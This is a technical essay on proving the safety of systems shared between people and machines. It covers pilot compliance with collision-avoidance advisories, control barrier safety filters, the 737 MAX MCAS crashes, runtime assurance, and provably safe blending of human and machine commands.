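Radar data cannot directly test the 5-second limit because the tracking system updates every 4 seconds and the messages carry no time stamp. An advisory may have appeared up to 4 seconds before its first record, which makes pilots look faster than they are, while lag in the tracking software makes them look slower. Michalski and Drozdowski did not investigate why pilots departed from the advice. Pilots often failed to follow advisories at high altitude as well as low, so the common explanation that pilots at low altitude can see the other aircraft and judge the situation for themselves seems incomplete.

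A few seconds' delay greatly reduces the height gained. If the pilot of a level aircraft is advised to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, starts after 5 seconds and pulls up at a quarter of g, the aircraft reaches the advised rate 8.1 seconds after the advisory, having gained 39 feet. It has gained 100 feet, half the thickness of the collision zone, after about 10.6 seconds. If the pilot starts after 9 seconds instead, the aircraft has gained only about 10 feet by then and takes until 14.6 seconds to gain 100. Once both are climbing steadily, the late aircraft stays 100 feet lower, 25 feet for each second of delay, unless its pilot climbs faster than advised. In the radar study, 22 level aircraft received a climb advisory. By Method B, two of their pilots followed it and 15 did not respond.

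### A floor under the probability of safety

Let A be the event that all the proof's assumptions hold in an encounter, and G the event that no near-collision occurs. Then

P(G) = P(A)·P(G given A) + P(not A)·P(G given not A) ≥ P(A)·P(G given A).

The inequality holds because the second term cannot be negative. If the theorem applies whenever A holds, P(G given A) is 1 and the floor is P(A). For example, if we take Method B's 55% as P(A), the floor is 55%, though this ignores the assumptions about sensors and the intruder, as well as the differences between TCAS II and ACAS X.

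The other 45% of encounters can still end without a near-collision. If 99% of them do, P(G) is 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.99, or about 99.6%. The proof cannot supply the 99% figure, so estimating the accident rate requires separate evidence about what happens when pilots do not follow the advice.

Many advisories concern aircraft that are in no danger. Londner and Moss (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, cite an analysis of US radar data in which 51% of advisories came when the aircraft were safely separated by 500 feet of altitude, and another 12% during approaches to parallel runways. They caution that failing to follow an advisory does not necessarily make a flight unsafe.

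In some encounters, however, the aircraft will come too close unless the pilot responds correctly. P(G given not A) is then near zero, and the floor is close to the actual probability of safety. Michalski and Drozdowski's data suggest how much the response matters, though from only a few cases. Among close encounters with a single descend advisory, the average vertical separation was 407 feet when pilots followed it (four cases), 295 feet when they responded too weakly (12 cases) and 60 feet when they went the wrong way (two cases).

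The average compliance rate across all encounters may be a misleading guide to how often pilots comply in these ones. Londner and Moss used 80,955 US encounters to model how the chance of a response varies with factors such as the type of aircraft, its vertical speed and the distance to the intruder. In simulations of dangerous encounters, they found that standard models, which treat every encounter alike, may underestimate the risk of collision. Their test of compliance was lenient because the radar data were too coarse to measure reaction times. A pilot passed by reaching 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds.

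### The other crew

A crew can follow its advisory and still collide if another of the proof's assumptions fails. In July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were converging at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend, but TCAS then issued advisories for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board. Jeannin and colleagues attribute the collision to the conflicting instructions from TCAS and air traffic control.

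The ACAS X proof assumes that the intruder's vertical speed stays constant. For the Boeing, the intruder was the Tupolev, whose crew had received a conflicting instruction and acted on it. A theorem about the Boeing would therefore need an assumption about the Tupolev's crew as well as the Boeing's.

Guidance from IATA and EUROCONTROL tells pilots to follow an advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Warnings of a stall, wind shear or approaching ground take priority over the advisory. A well-trained crew will therefore sometimes rightly break the proof's assumption on purpose.

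Later proofs allow the intruder to manoeuvre. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) models the encounter as a game between two players. The pilot chooses an acceleration, and the intruder can then change its own vertical acceleration any number of times, up to a limit c. If the original proof requires the pilot to accelerate at a, the winning strategy is to accelerate at a + c, so that the aircraft still accelerate apart at a or more in the worst case. In another model, the intruder can change how fast the two aircraft close horizontally, but cannot turn round and chase the other aircraft.

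These proofs assume less about the intruder but require more of the pilot. If the standard response is a quarter of g and the intruder can also use a quarter of g, the pilot needs half of g. The conclusion is also weaker in one respect, because Jeannin and colleagues proved that every response within the limits is safe, whereas Cleaveland and colleagues proved only that at least one safe response always exists. They acknowledge that a pilot who isn't paying attention may not choose it. Their model that combines a vertically manoeuvring intruder with later advisories also assumes that the pilot reacts without delay. To apply the result to real flights, somebody would have to show that pilots find the safe response and fly it in time.

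### Monitoring the assumption in service

An aircraft's own recordings can test the assumption more precisely than radar can. Michalski and Drozdowski say that such data would overcome the limitations of their study but are hard to obtain for logistical, commercial and legal reasons. Airlines can analyse recordings from their own fleets.

The model used by Jeannin and colleagues requires that, at every moment after the permitted delay, an aircraft given a climb advisory is either climbing at the advised rate or faster, or accelerating upwards at the required rate or more. A computer can test the assumption by checking each recorded advisory against this requirement. It should also record how the pilot failed, because different failures affect the proof differently. If pilots typically take 9 seconds, an engineer can substitute that number for the delay in the theorem and recompute the safe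 regions, which will be smaller, without a new proof. In the first check of the table, the number of states in which no advisory was safe rose from 10.4 billion with an immediate response to 13.5 billion with a 5-second delay, when the pilot could accelerate at up to half of g before responding. A pilot who never responds, or who continues to manoeuvre in the wrong direction, breaks the assumption whatever delay it allows.

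Collecting enough evidence takes a long time because advisories are rare. The European data contained 1,256 first advisories in about nine million flight hours, or about one every 7,000 hours. An airline that flies 100,000 hours a year can expect about 14 a year. To show with 95% confidence that pilots comply at least 99% of the time, the airline would need 299 independent responses without a single failure, which would take more than 20 years. Airlines would have to pool their data and still report each type of advisory separately, since a good overall rate could hide poor responses to climb advisories.

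Checking responses to advisories also misses flights where the system cannot issue them. Michalski and Drozdowski found that, over 14 days, 0.6% of airline flights had TCAS in a mode that provides traffic warnings but no resolution advisories, and another 1.4% had it out of service, switched off or not installed. Monitoring therefore has to include the system's settings.

ACAS X also checks during the encounter whether the pilot was complying with the previous advisory a moment earlier. This is part of the state it looks up in its table, so it can account for a missed advisory when it chooses the next one, but by then there is less time left to respond.

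If monitoring shows that pilots often break the assumption, airlines can give crews feedback and more training, as Michalski and Drozdowski recommend. Another option is to automate the response, as Airbus does with an autopilot mode that flies the advised manoeuvre itself. IATA and EUROCONTROL tell crews to disengage the autopilot and fly manually if it does not hold the commanded vertical speed. The assumption about reaction time then applies to the autopilot, which engineers can test repeatedly before anyone flies with it. The remaining assumption about the crew is that they do not disengage the autopilot while it is flying the manoeuvre correctly.

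## Deciding whether the person or the safety filter has final authority

When an autopilot flies an avoidance manoeuvre, the designer has to decide what happens if the pilot pulls the other way. The same decision arises for any safety filter, a component that checks each command and changes those that would break a safety property. The filter can act after the person, which gives it final authority, or before, which lets the person replace its output.

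Suppose the filter acts last in the car from the braking example. The driver presses a pedal, the filter reads the command, and only the filter's output reaches the engine and brakes. The theorem to prove is that from any state in the verified set, and for any command the driver gives, the filter's output keeps the car in that set. Because the filter can override the driver's commands, the only remaining assumption about people is that nobody switches the filter off or tampers with it.

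If the driver acts last, as with emergency brakes built to the United Nations regulation, the theorem covers only the time without an override.

Some machines mix the person's command with their own. Mixing two collision-free commands can produce an unsafe one, so the filter has to come after the mixing, as it does in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues, 2026).

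### The control barrier function

Designers often use a control barrier function to build a filter that acts last. They start with a function h of the system's state whose sign encodes whether the system is inside the safe region (Uzun and Yildiz, 2026, *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*). h is zero or positive inside the region and negative outside it. The brake's margin, h = d − v²/(2b), is such a function.

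The filter then permits only commands that satisfy

dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0,

where α is a function that is zero at h = 0 and increases with h. The simplest choice is α(h) = γh, with a positive constant γ. The condition then limits how fast the margin may shrink, to γh per second. A large margin may shrink quickly and a small one only slowly, and at h = 0 it may not shrink at all. It follows that h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt), so a margin that starts positive stays positive. For h to count as a control barrier function, every state in the safe region must have at least one command that satisfies the condition.

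Finally, the filter chooses the permitted command u closest to the person's command by minimising the squared distance ‖u − u_person‖². If the person's command is already permitted, it passes through unchanged. When dh/dt depends linearly on the command, this minimisation is a quadratic program, which computers can solve very quickly.

For the car, let u be the acceleration, which is negative when braking. The distance shrinks at rate v and the speed changes at rate u, so

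dh/dt = −v(1 + u/b).

Full braking, u = −b, makes this zero, as before. Putting it into the condition and solving for u gives

u ≤ −b + γbh/v.

The filter applies the lower of the driver's acceleration and this limit. While h ≥ 0, the limit never requires more than full braking, so the brakes can always achieve it.

For the car at 50 m and 25 m/s with b = 7 m/s², h is 5.4 m. If γ is 1 per second, the filter brakes at 5.5 m/s² when the driver tries to hold the speed constant, but it doesn't intervene if the driver is already braking at 6 m/s². With γ = 5 per second, the acceleration limit is slightly above zero, so the driver may still hold the speed for a moment.

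The constant γ therefore sets how early the filter acts. If a driver approaches an obstacle at a steady 25 m/s, the filter first intervenes 69.6 m away with γ = 1 and 49.6 m away with γ = 5. Braking begins gently with γ = 1, but with γ = 5 it goes from zero to almost full in a fraction of a second. Both values prevent the collision in the model, which assumes that the filter corrects the command continuously. A real filter acts at intervals and needs a version of the condition that looks one step ahead.

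### Racing drivers under a filter

In *Safety with Agency*, Lidard and colleagues (2025) had 83 people drive in a realistic racing simulator with a filter of this type, which they could not override.

No simple formula gives the margin of a racing car in a corner. In its place, Oh and colleagues used a safety value V(x). From state x, it is the smallest distance to the track edge or another car that would ever occur if the car were driven as safely as possible from then on. Q(x, u) is the same quantity if the car first carries out command u. The filter picks the command closest to the driver's that satisfies

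Q(x, u) ≥ γV(x).

Here γ lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value makes the filter more cautious. Oh and colleagues set γ to 0.7, so one command could use up at most 30% of the remaining safety value. The filter ran 30 times a second.

They proved that the exact V is a valid barrier function and that a permitted command always exists if the car starts in a safe state. The second result holds because the safest command gives Q = V, and V is at least γV when V is not negative.

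Nobody can compute the exact V for this car, since the filter takes 133 numbers as input. Oh and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate it, which took more than three weeks. The theorem covers the exact function, and they did not establish that the learned one is a valid barrier. The learned Q had large enough errors that the filter's safety record was unsatisfactory when it searched all possible commands. They then restricted the search to 2,000 candidates between the driver's command and that of a second network, trained to drive as safely as possible. They also did not treat the opposing car as an adversary in training, because a filter that guards against deliberate side-swiping would make overtaking impossible. The filter therefore did well in tests, but there is no proof that the car stays on the track or avoids collisions.

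The participants drove a racing car around the Silverstone circuit with one slower opponent. One group of 29 had the new filter. Another 29 had a "last-resort" filter, which used the same learned function but did nothing until the car reached the edge of the safe set, and then took over completely. The remaining 25 had no filter. Everyone drove for five minutes without help, ten minutes under their group's condition and five more without help. They were told only that they might receive AI assistance in the ten-minute session.

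Drivers with the new filter had almost no failures, significantly fewer than drivers with no filter. The improvement came from staying on the track, since the difference in collisions was not significant. The two filters did not differ significantly in safety, but they intervened differently.

| | New filter | Last-resort filter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of driving time with an intervention | 30.3% | 19.7% |
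| Average change to the driver's command | 0.184 | 0.305 |

The change combines steering, throttle and brake, each on a scale from −1 to 1.

After each session the drivers rated statements such as "I felt I was in control of the vehicle throughout the race." Those with the new filter reported significantly more control than those with the last-resort filter, although the new filter intervened for more of the time. This suggests that people mind a few large corrections more than many small ones. Drivers without a filter gave the highest ratings on average, but these were not significantly higher than the ratings from the new filter's group. Oh and colleagues conclude that their filter does not compromise the driver's control compared with having none. That conclusion is too strong, because a study with fewer than 30 people in each group could easily have missed a modest loss of control.

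Drivers may also have come to rely too much on the filter. In the final session, lap times rose in both groups that had lost their filter and fell in the group that never had one, though the differences were not significant. Such changes in driving don't affect a proof about a filter with final authority, but they matter if the filter fails or somebody turns it off.

### A monitor that checks a human driver

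Runtime assurance is a broader approach that includes safety filters. It combines an unverified controller with a simpler, verified backup and a mechanism that switches to the backup before safety is lost. The proof needs to cover only the backup and the switching mechanism. Abate, Feron and Coogan (2019) point out in *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* that the unverified controller can be a human operator.

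The test-bed was a one-tenth-scale car that a person drove with a gamepad. The rule, borrowed from the film *Back to the Future*, required the car to be going faster than 2 m/s when it passed a "clock tower" 2.54 m from the start. The car was also allowed to stop before the tower. The backup controller braked to a stop, which it could do in time if the speed in m/s was at most 1.66 − 0.69x, where x is the distance travelled in metres. These states formed the verified set before the tower.

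A car that stays in this set can never pass the tower, because its speed is always below 2 m/s. Abate and colleagues therefore let the driver leave the set if their upcoming commands provably lead back into it. Passing the tower fast enough also counts as coming back, because the car can then no longer break the rule. At each step, the mechanism computes every state the car could reach under those commands, allowing for a bounded disturbance such as drag. If all the outcomes are acceptable, it carries out the first command and stores the rest. If not, it discards the new commands and carries out the ones it stored at the previous step.

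The proof is by induction. The car starts in the verified set, and whenever it leaves, the mechanism already has a checked sequence that brings it back. The theorem holds even if the driver is incompetent or ill-intentioned, provided that the model of the car is right, the disturbance stays within its bound and the computer finishes each check in time.

In the run that Abate and colleagues describe, the driver's first commands would take the car past the tower fast enough, so the mechanism let the car leave the verified set. The driver's next commands might have made the car too slow, so the mechanism replaced them with the stored sequence, and the car passed the tower at sufficient speed. Braking would have been the wrong backup at that point. The run shows that the mechanism can work on real hardware, but one scenario is not enough to tell how often it would fail or what drivers think of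 it.

The method requires the driver's commands in advance, which people don't normally supply. Abate and colleagues worked around this by delaying every command by 250 milliseconds, so the mechanism always had a short queue to examine. At 25 m/s a car covers 6.25 m in that time, more than the whole margin in the braking example. With the delay, a careful driver who braked at 50 m would be too late, and only the filter could prevent the collision.

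### When the filter is wrong

A filter acts on its sensor readings. Suppose the car's radar shows an obstacle 20 m ahead on an empty motorway. At 25 m/s the filter calculates h = −24.6 m and brakes as hard as it can. The driver can see that the road is clear but can't release the brakes if the filter has final authority. The theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes the measured distance is correct.

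The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show how dangerous a false reading can be. The aircraft's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. It activated in manual flight with the flaps retracted, when the angle of attack (the angle at which the air meets the wing) appeared too high. Like a safety filter, MCAS was meant to keep the aircraft away from a dangerous region and could act against the pilot. However, it did not check pilots' commands as a filter does, and the accident reports mention no formal proof about it.

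According to the final *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, although the aircraft has two. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped the stabiliser from moving nose-down. Boeing disabled that cutout while MCAS was active, because MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling back. Pilots could still stop or reverse MCAS with the trim switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS activated again five seconds after they released the switches. Two other switches cut off the stabiliser's motor altogether.

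On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, the left sensor read about 21 degrees too high. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, counts more than 20 further activations over the last six minutes. The crew countered them until the last few, which they did not fully reverse. By then a pilot was pulling on the column with 103 pounds of force, more than the 75 pounds the regulations allow. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

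On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, the left sensor read 59 degrees higher than the right. Preliminary findings cited by the NTSB indicate that the crew cut off the motor while the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down. The switches appear to have been back on about half a minute before impact. MCAS activated once more, and all 157 people on board died.

The pilots had final authority in principle, but to use it they had to work out what was wrong. KNKT found that neither the manuals nor the training mentioned MCAS. Boeing followed official guidance in assuming that a crew would respond within three seconds, and also assumed they would trim away the force on the column. The Lion Air captain pulled back in less than two seconds but did not use the trim switches until MCAS had been moving the stabiliser for ten seconds. Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the stabiliser's movement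 but not the false sensor reading behind it, so the test pilots never experienced the vibrating control column or the airspeed and altitude warnings that the false reading caused in the real cockpits.

A different crew had flown the Lion Air aircraft with the same fault on its previous flight. It took them 3 minutes and 40 seconds, and 12 MCAS activations, to work out that they should cut off the motor, and they landed safely. MCAS was also not the only cause of the Lion Air crash. The final report lists nine contributing factors (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*).

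The accidents are a strong argument against giving authority to a machine that relies on a single sensor. They are also evidence against relying on an override that works only if the crew diagnose the fault while several alarms are sounding.

### Which mistake does more harm

The choice of final authority matters only when the person and the filter disagree. Let q be the probability that the filter is right in such a case. Let C_person be the harm if the person wrongly prevails, and C_filter the harm if the filter wrongly prevails. Giving the filter final authority does less harm on average if

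q > C_filter / (C_filter + C_person).

If needless braking does a tenth as much harm as a missed obstacle, the filter should prevail whenever q, its probability of being right, is above 1/11, or about 9%. If both mistakes are equally harmful, q has to be above 1/2.

Reliable sensors do not guarantee a high q. Boeing told the investigators of 25 stall warning activations, false or genuine, on 737s during or shortly after take-off in more than 240 million flight hours, or about one per ten million hours. Most were due to faulty angle-of-attack readings. But Boeing did not expect crews to encounter MCAS in normal operation, so genuine MCAS activations would have been rare too, and a large share of all MCAS activations may have been false.

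The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which entered service on F-16 fighters in 2014, leaves final authority with the pilot. It predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. The designers put avoiding harm and not impeding the pilot ahead of preventing crashes, so the system intervenes only when there is almost no time left, and the pilot can override it.

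A theorem about this system would have to assume that the pilot doesn't override it. That assumption holds for a pilot who has blacked out in a hard turn, but a disoriented pilot could still override the system. Because the system acts late, it seldom interferes with a pilot who is deliberately flying low, so pilots have little reason to fight it or switch it off. A mistaken intervention is also likely to do less harm than one by MCAS, since pulling up usually gains height while pushing the nose down loses it.

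Uzun and Yildiz, who cite MCAS as a motivation, apply the barrier condition to the automation instead of the pilot. In their model, the aircraft receives the sum of the pilot's command and the automation's. The filter changes only the automation's command, replacing it with the closest permitted value. They design the barriers so that zero assistance always satisfies the conditions, which means switching the automation off is always permitted.

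Uzun and Yildiz's barriers keep the pilot's workload within limits, measured by how large the pilot's control inputs are and how fast they change. The limits come from a simulated copy of the pilot and aircraft flying without assistance, and another barrier keeps the real aircraft close to the copy. If the limits adapted to the actual flight instead, they could gradually loosen as faulty automation made the pilot work harder. Uzun and Yildiz proved that the filter keeps the system within these barriers, and they tested it in simulations of an F-16 with unsafe automation. But the proof doesn't rule out a crash, and it assumes that the pilot behaves like a simple mathematical model of a well-trained pilot.

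### Designs in between

One compromise is to let the driver override the filter for a limited time. If the car enforces the limit, the proof doesn't have to assume that the driver keeps overrides short. Half a second of acceleration at 3 m/s² from 25 m/s uses 18.4 m of margin, so the car would allow such an override only if h is at least 18.4 m, and would refuse another until the margin is large enough again. With these rules, the car provably never hits the obstacle in the model, whatever the driver does. However, control returns to the filter even if the filter is wrong. The trim switches on the 737 MAX worked much like a time-limited override, because MCAS resumed after five seconds using the same false reading.

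A designer could also allow overrides only inside the verified set. Before each command takes effect, the filter checks whether the car would still be in the set one step later. With steps of a tenth of a second and h = 5.4 m, a driver could hold 25 m/s for two steps, which leaves about 0.4 m, and then the filter would brake. The proof again holds for every driver. But this is the last-resort filter from the racing study, and it still has final authority when a command would take the car out of the set. Abate and colleagues' stored sequences give the driver more freedom because they allow the car to leave the set temporarily, but they only work if the commands are known in advance.

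A designer can also limit the strength of the machine's action so that the person can always overpower it. Boeing said after the crashes that the redesigned MCAS activates only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and is limited so that pilots can override it with the control column. A designer could then try to prove that the pilot can hold the aircraft level whatever the automation does. The proof would not depend on the sensors, but it would assume that the pilot pulls hard enough. The limit also weakens protection when the machine is right. If the emergency brake could slow the car at only 3 m/s², false braking would be much less dangerous, but the car in the example would hit the obstacle at 18 m/s.

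The last design lets the person override at any time but requires a recorded reason. The designer then can't prove anything about safety during the override, but can prove properties of the software, for example that no override takes effect without an entry in the log. In a car there is no time to give a reason first, so the driver would have to add it afterwards. The requirement fits slower decisions better, such as a nurse's decision to exceed the dose limit on an infusion pump. If somebody later checks each entry to see whether the person or the filter was right, the designer can also use the log to estimate q, which is needed to decide whether the person should keep final authority.

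## Combining the commands of person and machine

Many robots give neither party final authority. They use blending, in which the robot executes a weighted mix of the person's command and the machine's. Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, writes the executed command as

u = K_h·u_h + K_R·u_R, with K_h + K_R = 1,

where u_h is the person's command and u_R is the machine's. The weights can change from moment to moment. Designers usually set them by rules of thumb, such as how reliable the operator seems. The formula is common in powered wheelchairs that help with steering. A component guarantee about u_R does not carry over to u, because u is a command that neither party chose.

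### Two safe paths with an unsafe average

Suppose a robot is heading for an obstacle and has room to pass on either side. The person steers left and the machine steers right. Both paths are safe, but Trautman points out that their average can run into the obstacle.

Suppose the obstacle extends 1 m to each side of the robot's line of travel, and the person aims to pass 2 m to the left of that line while the machine aims to pass 2 m to the right. If the person's weight is w, the blended path passes 4w − 2 metres to the left of the line, so the robot hits the obstacle whenever w is between 1/4 and 3/4. At lower weights the machine largely overrides a person whose choice was safe, and at higher weights the person gets little help.

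The average is unsafe because the set of safe paths is not convex. A set is convex if every weighted average of two of its members also belongs to it. The paths to the left of the obstacle form a convex set, and so do the paths to the right, but together they have a gap in the middle.

One possible repair is a guard that ignores the person's command when it is unsafe. This doesn't help in the obstacle example, where the person's command is safe. Trautman argues in a later paper, *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, that a guard can also fail in traffic. It protects the car when a startled driver looks up and jerks the wheel. But when the car has to merge into heavy traffic, the driver may see an opening (perhaps another driver has made eye contact) while the machine finds no route it rates as safe enough. The guard then overrides the driver every time and the car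 never moves, which a safety property permits.

Trautman proposed keeping several possible paths for each party and choosing the combination that scores best on safety, efficiency and agreement. In the obstacle example, the machine would switch to its second choice and go left with the person. He proved that averaging is in general worse by this measure when either party has more than one plausible path. However, the score is a probability, so the chosen path is safe only if the model assigns unsafe paths a very low probability. He supported the method with thought experiments but did not test it.

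A stricter alternative divides the safe region into convex pieces. *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints* (Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues, 2025) computes a verified set for each piece in advance. At every step, a solver chooses a piece and the command closest to the person's that keeps the system in it. The solver therefore does not correct a person who steers safely to the left. The guarantee holds for any user, as long as the system follows a linear model with bounded disturbances. In a simulated task with 66 participants, the method reduced workload and improved performance, trust and perceived control.

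### When a blend is safe

If the set of safe commands is convex and contains both the person's command and the machine's, every blend of the two is safe. For example, the emergency brake's filter permits any acceleration below a limit, so if the driver's and the machine's commands are both below it, their average is too. More generally, the control barrier condition permits a convex set of commands whenever the margin's rate of change depends linearly on the command. If the only safe options are to swerve left or right, no single condition of that kind can describe the safe commands.

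Convexity doesn't help if one of the commands is unsafe. Suppose the driver holds the speed constant while the machine brakes fully, and the driver has weight w. The car then brakes at (1 − w)b. Putting this into the barrier condition from the braking example gives

w ≤ γh/v.

At 50 m and 25 m/s, with γ = 1 per second, the driver's weight can be at most 0.21. But keeping the weight fixed at 0.2 would still end in a collision, because the car would brake at 5.6 m/s² and need 55.8 m to stop. The permitted weight falls as the margin h shrinks and reaches zero at the edge of the verified set, where only the machine's command is safe.

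A blend with a weight that behaves in this way can be safe for every driver or pilot. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe one they built for the VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter. Their system, Guardrails, simulates a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight, over the next few seconds from the aircraft's current state and finds the smallest margin along the way. While that margin is large, the pilot's command passes through unchanged. As it shrinks, the weight shifts smoothly to the backup manoeuvre, which has full control when the margin reaches zero. The proof requires only that the backup manoeuvre be safe at the boundary, so it needs no assumptions about the pilot.

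Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails in fourteen scenarios over five flights, with limits on g-forces, altitude and geographical position. The aircraft stayed within the limits every time, even when the pilot tried to break them. Fourteen scenarios are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show the method can work on a real aircraft.

This blend has practical drawbacks. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) shows that one provably safe version makes the system oscillate at the boundary of the safe region. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), a designer who wants a proof for every state may have to bring in the backup earlier than necessary. The two commands can also cancel out, so the system comes to rest somewhere neither command was meant to take it.

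### Designing a blend to meet a probability

Some designers settle for a weaker property, that the system succeeds with at least a stated probability. In *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control*, Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2019) model the robot as a Markov decision process, which lists the states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A strategy specifies how likely each action is in each state. "Up" and "right" on a grid cannot be averaged, so they blend the person's and the machine's action probabilities instead. If the person always chooses "up", the machine always chooses "right", and both have equal weight, the blended strategy gives each move a probability of one half.

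This removes the halfway command, but a blend can still be worse than either strategy. Suppose the person always passes an obstacle on the left and the machine always passes it on the right, and either would cut back across and hit the obstacle if the robot were on the other side. Neither collides when acting alone. With equal weights, the first choice puts the robot on one side, and the next choice has an even chance of sending it back across. The blend therefore collides half the time, so the proof has to be about the blended strategy itself.

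Cubuktepe and colleagues record people's commands in a simulator. They use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from these commands how much the person cares about things such as the distance to an obstacle, and turns the result into a strategy. They then look for the strategy that meets the requirement and differs least from the person's, measured by the largest change in the probability of any action in any state.

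To find it, the algorithm tries a maximum change, checks whether any strategy within that distance meets the requirement, and repeats, each time halving the interval that contains the answer. Ten checks narrow the interval to about 0.001. Each check is easy because, with the maximum change fixed, the constraints are linear in how often the robot is expected to take each action in each state. The last step is to compute the machine strategy that, mixed with the person's, gives the strategy found.

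### A worked example

A small example from Jansen, Cubuktepe and Topcu (2016), in *Synthesis of Shared Control Protocols with Provable Safety and Performance Guarantees*, shows how the numbers fit together. In the starting state the robot chooses action a or b, and if it gets to a middle state it chooses c or d. It can reach the bad state only from the middle state, and the probability of doing so must be at most 0.21. (The 2019 paper repeats the example but prints this inequality the wrong way round.)

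Action a leads to the middle state with probability 0.6. Always choosing a and c reaches the bad state with probability 0.36, so c must lead from the middle state to the bad state with probability 0.6. Always choosing b and d gives 0.16, and choosing evenly between a and b, then between c and d, gives 0.25. The only values that fit both results are 0.4 for b and 0.4 for d, which give the even mix a 0.5 chance at each step, and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

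Now let w be the weight of the safe strategy (b and d) in a mix with the risky one (a and c). Each step towards the bad state has probability 0.6(1 − w) + 0.4w, so the requirement is

(0.6 − 0.2w)² ≤ 0.21.

Taking square roots gives 0.6 − 0.2w ≤ 0.458, so w must be at least about 0.71.

Jansen and colleagues take the even mix as the person's strategy, so the smallest sufficient change raises the probability of the safe actions from 50% to 71%. If person and machine have equal weight, the machine must choose the safe actions 92% of the time, because the average of 50% and 92% is 71%. The person's weight can be at most 0.58, since above that even a machine that always chooses the safe actions cannot raise the combined probability to 71%.

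All of this assumes that the person chooses evenly. The table shows the same blends when the person always chooses the risky actions.

| Person's weight | Machine chooses the safe actions | Risk if the person chooses evenly | Risk if the person always chooses the risky actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 100% | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| 0.50 | 92% | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| 0.10 | 73% | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 0.29 | 100% | 0.18 | 0.21 |

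Only the blend in the last row meets the limit for every person. In that blend, the machine always chooses the safe actions, and its weight of 0.71 is enough by itself to meet the limit. Relying on the inferred strategy lets the designer double the person's weight from 0.29 to 0.58, but the proof then needs an assumption about the person.

### The wheelchair and the drone

Cubuktepe and colleagues ran the algorithm on wheelchair models with up to 40,000 states to see how well it scales. The main case study used the smallest, an 8 × 8 grid with 2,304 states, on which a wheelchair had to reach a target without hitting a moving vacuum cleaner. Five people steered it in a simulator. One participant's inferred strategy succeeded with probability 0.546, below the required 0.7. The algorithm met the requirement without changing any action's probability by more than 0.03. Such small changes are enough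 because they add up over many moves. An earlier method needed a change of 0.15.

In the drone study, three people directed a simulated aircraft that had to patrol three regions while avoiding two enemy aircraft and restricted zones. The inferred strategy succeeded about half the time, and a maximum change of 0.038 raised its success probability to 0.7. Adding a deadline required a much larger maximum change, 0.598 for a required probability of 0.9 and a short expected time between regions, so in some states the blend would behave quite unlike the person.

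The proof applies only if people behave according to the inferred strategy, as Jansen and colleagues state. Estimating that strategy takes a lot of data. Cubuktepe and colleagues calculate that it takes 1,060 samples to get within 0.05 of the true probability of success with 99% confidence. That calculation assumes the person intends every command to meet the requirement. The standard bound behind it also assumes the samples are independent, but successive commands from one person probably are not.

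People may change their behaviour once the machine starts helping, and more data would not solve this problem. Cubuktepe and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes people do not adapt to the assistance. A wheelchair user who finds that the chair avoids the vacuum cleaner may stop watching for it, and the strategy inferred from unaided driving would then be wrong.

Jansen and colleagues also altered the drone operators' strategy and ran the algorithm again. Even when the alteration was as large as 0.5, the blend had to differ from the new strategy by only 0.037 to reach 0.7, but the machine's own strategy changed by about 0.5. A new proof is therefore possible for a person who behaves differently, but it requires a new machine strategy, which took about twelve minutes to compute. They did not report how well the old machine strategy worked with the altered human one. They also had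 one participant drive again with the blend and observed that it mostly corrected deliberately bad choices, but they gave no success rate for those runs.

### A filter after the blend

If a safety filter checks the blended command, the proof no longer depends on the weights or on the person's strategy. Guler and colleagues took this approach with BarrierIK, for a robot arm with seven joints. The person and the machine each propose a position for the arm's hand, and the system blends the two, giving the machine less weight the further apart the positions are. BarrierIK then calculates joint angles that bring the hand close to the blended position. It applies a barrier condition to the distance between the arm and the nearest obstacle, minus a safety margin.

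Guler and colleagues first tested the arm without a person, in 40 simulated runs per task. They compared BarrierIK with a version that had no obstacle avoidance and one that penalized closeness to an obstacle but weighed that penalty against other goals. In one task the arm had to follow a path through a shelf, and they made the path cut slightly into its frame.

| Average collisions per run | No avoidance | Closeness as a cost | BarrierIK |
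|---|---|---|---|
| Shelf | 44.1 | 19.3 | 16.8 |
| Moving obstacles | 13.4 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

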